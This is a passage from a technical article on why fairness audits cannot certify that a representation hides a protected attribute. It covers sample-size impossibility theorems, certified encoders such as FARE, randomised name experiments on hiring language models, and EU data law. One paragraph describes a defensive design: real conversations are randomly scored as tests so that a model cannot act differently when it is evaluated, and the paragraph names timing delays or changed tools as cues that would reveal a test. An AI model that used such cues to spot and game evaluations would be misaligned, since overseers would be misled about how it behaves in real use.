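| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |

The encoder that looked perfect on the first test had the worst result on the second.

Trying more probes or collecting more data may not reveal whether a representation contains information about a person's group. Imagine a representation made of 40 yes-or-no entries, with all of the roughly one trillion combinations equally likely. In one case, a separate coin toss, unrelated to the representation, determines each person's group. In another, a single coin toss for each combination determines the group of everyone with that combination. The representation contains no information about the group in the first case and a full bit in the second.

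An auditor who samples 20,000 people in either world will almost certainly see 20,000 different combinations, since the chance of any repeat is about 0.02%. Each combination comes with a group that looks like the result of a fresh coin toss. The data are then the same in both worlds, so no method can tell them apart, and any method that reliably classifies the first world as safe will also classify the second as safe.

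Real representations are usually more orderly, with similar vectors belonging to similar people. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) relies on this kind of order to estimate the error rate of the best possible classifier. It assumes that each group's probability density is smooth and has fixed upper and lower limits. Those assumptions exclude the table of coin tosses, but the sample cannot confirm them, so the auditor has to accept them on other grounds.

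### A ceiling on certified lower bounds

There is also a limit on how much leakage a sample can prove. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N samples of two variables into a lower bound on their mutual information. They require the bound to be correct with probability at least 99% whatever the distribution. Their theorem states that if N is at least 50, then with probability at least 96% the procedure returns no more than

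2 ln N + 5 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For 20,000 samples, the ceiling is about 36 bits.

The proof resembles the two-worlds example. For a sample of size N, McAllester and Stratos take a distribution with a very large number of rare values and replace those values with a shorter list, whose length is proportional to N². The sample will probably not contain any rare value twice under either distribution, so the two look alike. The altered distribution has entropy of at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A procedure that is safe for the altered distribution must therefore return a low number for the original too.

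This theorem matters when the withheld variable, such as the text of a confidential report, is much richer than a two-valued Z. Certifying a leak of 200 bits without assumptions would take about 10²⁹ samples, so a low certified figure for such a secret is weak evidence that little has leaked. A two-valued Z carries at most one bit, and the theorem does not prevent a proof that a representation reveals it.

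The theorem does not apply to upper bounds, to estimates without a guarantee, or to estimates that assume something about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos propose using the difference between two estimated entropies, which gave realistic results in their experiments but is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They also found an error in the proof of an earlier theorem stating that a manageable number of samples is enough for accurate estimates.

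### Conditioning on a continuous variable

Many claims of independence allow for some legitimate difference between people. A lender might say that its decisions do not depend on an applicant's group once income is known. Shah and Peters prove that nobody can test this claim without further assumptions if income is continuous, meaning that it can take any value in a range.

Their theorem shows that if a test raises a false alarm at most, say, 5% of the time whenever conditional independence holds, it also detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. The test therefore does no better than raising the alarm at random. This is still true if the variables are limited to a fixed range, or if the decision is yes-or-no and there are two groups.

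A continuous variable can carry information in its distant decimal places. Suppose that among people with nearly the same income, a lender approves group A more often than group B. The decision may depend on the group. Or it may depend only on income, including its hundredth decimal place, and these distant digits happen to reveal the group. Under the second explanation, the decision is independent of group given income, and a finite sample cannot rule that explanation out. A test that must not report dependence in the second case therefore cannot report it in the first.

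The second explanation is absurd for real incomes, so practical tests can work. They need an assumption that rules it out, and Shah and Peters conclude that choosing one takes knowledge of the problem. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists several that researchers have used, including smoothness and a known distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable. It studies a different assumption, that one variable tends to rise with the other.

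Shah and Peters' own test replaces the general question with two predictions. Applied to the lender, it would work as follows:

1. Predict the group from income, and separately predict the decision from income.
2. For each applicant, multiply the two prediction errors together.
3. Check whether the average product differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

Suppose we predict the decision from income, and separately predict the group from income. If the decision depends on the group only through income, the errors of the two predictions should be uncorrelated. Testing for this correlation is valid if the product of the predictions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages at each income, shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. The test can miss a violation that cancels out, such as a model that favours group A at low incomes and group B at high ones.

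The theorem does not apply when the conditioning variable has only a few values. Equalized odds, for example, conditions on whether a borrower repays, so an auditor can compare the groups separately among those who repay and those who default. Each comparison then uses a smaller sample. If the auditor divides 10,000 people per group evenly into 100 categories, the margin of error in each category is up to 14 percentage points. Sorting incomes into bands also makes a test possible, but it changes the claim being tested, because the groups may still have different incomes within a band.

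### Limits built into the design

If no sample can show that an arbitrary representation is safe, a designer can restrict the representation so that its leakage has a known limit. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems in which a language model judges advice and an adviser's own report may influence the judgement that determines their pay. Outside audits cannot certify that this influence is small when the possible judgements are rich, so the paper recommends building the limit into the system.

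The simplest limit is on size. A representation with k possible values can hold at most log₂ k bits of information about anything. This limits how much of a long document can leak, but it doesn't help with a two-valued Z, which fits in one bit. The lender's postcode is a single bit and carries 0.53 bits about the group.

Adding noise gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the lender's system passes on an applicant's true postcode with probability 0.6 and the other postcode with probability 0.4. A model that sees only the noisy postcode cannot approve residents of one postcode at a rate more than 20 points above the other, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The gap between groups therefore cannot exceed 20 points in any city. For the lender's own applicants, it cannot exceed 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. The drawback is that the model receives the wrong postcode 40% of the time.

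This is a form of differential privacy applied to one applicant's inputs. The guarantee covers only what passes through the noise, so it would not cover an exact income supplied alongside the noisy postcode. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models with access to confidential records. Differential privacy limits how much a model's answers add to what an attacker already knows, but if job titles strongly predict salaries, the attacker can still infer a salary from a public job title. The paper calls this inference a baseline that even perfect privacy cannot remove.

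A guarantee about one kind of private information may also fail to cover another. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), which examines models of electrical brain recordings, proves that limiting how well an attacker can identify a person, or tell whether their data were in a dataset, does not limit how well the attacker can infer an attribute of that person.

### Encoders with computable leakage

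Balunović and colleagues' method, Fair Normalizing Flows, makes it possible to calculate how well the best possible probe would do. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run backwards, so a researcher who knows the probability of each input can calculate the probability of each output. The method trains one flow for each group and pushes the two sets of outputs towards the same distribution.

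The best possible probe guesses the group under which a given output is more likely. When the groups are weighted equally, no probe can be right more than (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, where Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' output distributions give to any event. On the same census data, this limit was 61.1%, and the strongest probe tried reached 59.6%. Accuracy at predicting income, the actual task, was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the three encoders that had failed against new probes.

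The calculation requires the probability of every input within each group, which researchers have to estimate. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each group's estimated distribution is within ε/2 of the true one, Δ rises by at most ε, but they say that this error is often impossible to calculate. Their limit is therefore proved for the estimated distributions and supported by experiments on the real ones. To hide Z from later models, the method also requires each person's group, Z, as an input to choose the right flow, so a system built this way could not claim to be blind.

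*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids estimating a full distribution. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a small number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. Many people share each cell, so an auditor can count the members of each group in it, which was impossible in the example with a trillion combinations.

Let S be the accuracy of the best guess from the cells, with the groups weighted equally. The gap in decisions can never exceed 2S − 1. For the lender, the cells are the two postcodes, S is 0.9 and the limit is 80 points, which the North-only rule reaches. FARE does not know S exactly, so it calculates a safe upper limit in three steps, using separate data for the second and third:

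1. Bound the share of each group in the population.
2. Bound the mix of groups in every cell at once.
3. Bound the average over cells, allowing for chance in how many people fall into each.

The three steps may fail with probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the final certificate holds with 95% confidence. It requires the data to be independent samples from the population in question, but it requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the models that will use the representation.

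One reported certificate comes from a large set of health records. The task was to predict an index of chronic illness, and the protected attribute was whether a person was over or under 60. A classifier trained on the cells was 79.3% accurate and had a measured gap of 26.2 percentage points. The certificate bounded the gap at 39.1 points for any classifier trained on the same representation. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on it, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below that limit. The certificate is useful because it rules out larger gaps, although a gap of 39 points would still be far from fair.

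The number of cells determines how loose the certificate is. The figures below come from one setting of FARE on Californian income data, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 2.9 points | 6.7 points |
| 8 | 80.0% | 5.7 points | 11.3 points |
| 50 | 80.5% | 4.9 points | 19.1 points |

Using more cells keeps more useful detail but leaves fewer people in each, so the allowance for chance has to be larger. Jovanović and colleagues found that larger datasets gave tighter certificates.

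A later method, from Luo, Wang and colleagues' *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), lets the user choose the limit in advance. It trains an encoder, then a separate adversary to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's output. It then tests on fresh data whether the adversary's gap is below the limit with the chosen confidence. If not, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of trying again, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

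On three datasets, with 20 training sets each, the encoders stayed within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, as intended. They were usually more accurate than FARE's, whose certificates were often several times larger than the user's chosen limit. But with only 20 runs per dataset, even zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%.

The tighter guarantee also depends on a stronger assumption. Luo and colleagues prove it for the best possible adversary, but in practice they approximate that adversary with a trained network. If the network misses something that a better adversary would find, the certificate is unreliable for the same reason a failed probe is. FARE's certificates are looser partly because they do not depend on this approximation.

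### Randomising the withheld variable

Another approach is to break the association between Z and the other inputs. Researchers can do this by assigning names at random to invented job applicants, since they can't assign race at random to real people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used this method to test language models that screen candidates. It used 24,024 pairs of profiles across 6,006 real job postings, and each pair had one profile with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. Its design closely follows that of an earlier study of human employers.

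Because the researcher assigns names at random, a consistent difference in scores is an effect of the name and not of schooling or work history. Shah and Peters' theorem does not apply to this design, because the researcher knows the exact probability of each name for every profile.

However, the researcher has randomised names, which signal race but can also suggest other things. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) asked each model it audited to infer gender and ethnicity from the names, and all gave the intended answers. The paper still treats its results as responses to everything a name conveys, not to race alone.

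Experiments that randomise only names also miss the other proxies in real applications, so they will find nothing if a model ignores names but penalises certain schools or hobbies. *Beyond the Name* (2026) varies some of these other clues in anonymised CVs. It takes 20 CVs for jobs in Sydney and adds text that hints at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, with three levels of explicitness and two wordings of each. With one neutral version of each CV, this makes 20 × (1 + 5 × 3 × 2) = 620 variants. It keeps the applicant's declared languages constant, because software could delete that field by rule, and tests clues that would remain.

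Randomisation can guarantee that a model's answers carry no information about Z when the designer controls Z. For example, a developer who wants a model to behave the same whether or not a conversation is a test could let real conversations arrive as usual, then toss a coin to decide which ones to score as tests. The model's inputs then carry no information about Z, so by the bound in the previous section neither can its answers, whatever the model has learned. This holds only if the coin toss leaves no trace that the model can detect, such as a delay or a different set of tools. The method cannot test the model in dangerous situations that real users rarely create.

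### Obtaining data on Z

Apart from randomised experiments, every check on information requires data on which people belong to which group. A developer knows which conversations are tests, but a lender may have no record of race and may not be free to collect one. Papageorgiou (2024) explains in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* that European data protection law prohibits, in principle, processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health and several other characteristics. The AI Act, as Papageorgiou analysed it, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but only where strictly necessary.

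The law still applies when somebody infers Z from names or addresses. Papageorgiou argues that an inferred ethnicity counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong, and that an ordinary postcode can become sensitive when somebody uses it to infer ethnicity.

The accuracy of the inferences also varies between groups and can fall over time, and the errors can make a measured gap too small or too large. Suppose an auditor assumes that everyone in North belongs to group A and everyone in South to group B. The lender's past decisions, which depended on the group, had a true gap of 30 points, but the auditor would measure 67% − 43% = 24. The North-only model has a true gap of 80 points, but the auditor would measure 100 because the auditor and the model rely on the same proxy.

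### When the population changes

If the lender moved to a city where 99% of each group lived in its usual postcode, instead of 90%, the North-only model's gap would rise from 80 to 98 points, so a certificate of about 80 points would no longer hold.

The effect of a known change is easy to bound. If the probability of every event within each group changes by at most η, the largest possible gap rises by at most 2η. In the new city η is 0.09, so the bound allows the full increase of 18 points. But measuring η requires new data on Z, which an auditor could use to recalculate the certificate directly.

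Jovanović and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training FARE on Californian data from 2015 and testing it on data from 2016, with somewhat worse results. Luo and colleagues leave changes in the inputs or groups to future work, but their guarantee covers every possible task, so it still holds if later users want to predict a different outcome. The noisy postcode's 20-point limit holds in every city because it depends only on the noise.

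| Claim | Access needed | Strongest available evidence | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not receive Z | List of inputs | Inspection | Another input holds the same information |
| The output never responds to a named input | Program code | Formal proof | Proxies remain unrestricted |
| Approval rates are nearly equal across groups | Decisions and Z for a random sample | Confidence interval for the gap | The population changes, or the records of Z are wrong |
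| Decisions do not respond to a signal of Z, such as a name | Ability to submit invented cases | Randomised experiment | The signal suggests other traits, or real cases contain other clues |
| Decisions are independent of Z given legitimate factors | Decisions, Z and those factors | Separate comparisons when the factors have few values | Continuous factors make the test depend on assumptions |
| The model does not use information about Z in its representation | Internal values and the ability to change them | Intervention with later layers fixed | A second copy remains, or the change damages other information |
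| The program has no proxy use | Program code and data on Z | Exhaustive search of a small program | The proxy is spread over many weak steps |
| The representation contains little information about Z | Control over the encoder, and usually data on Z | Limit from added noise or a small number of cells | The limit is too loose, or a failed probe stands in for a proof |
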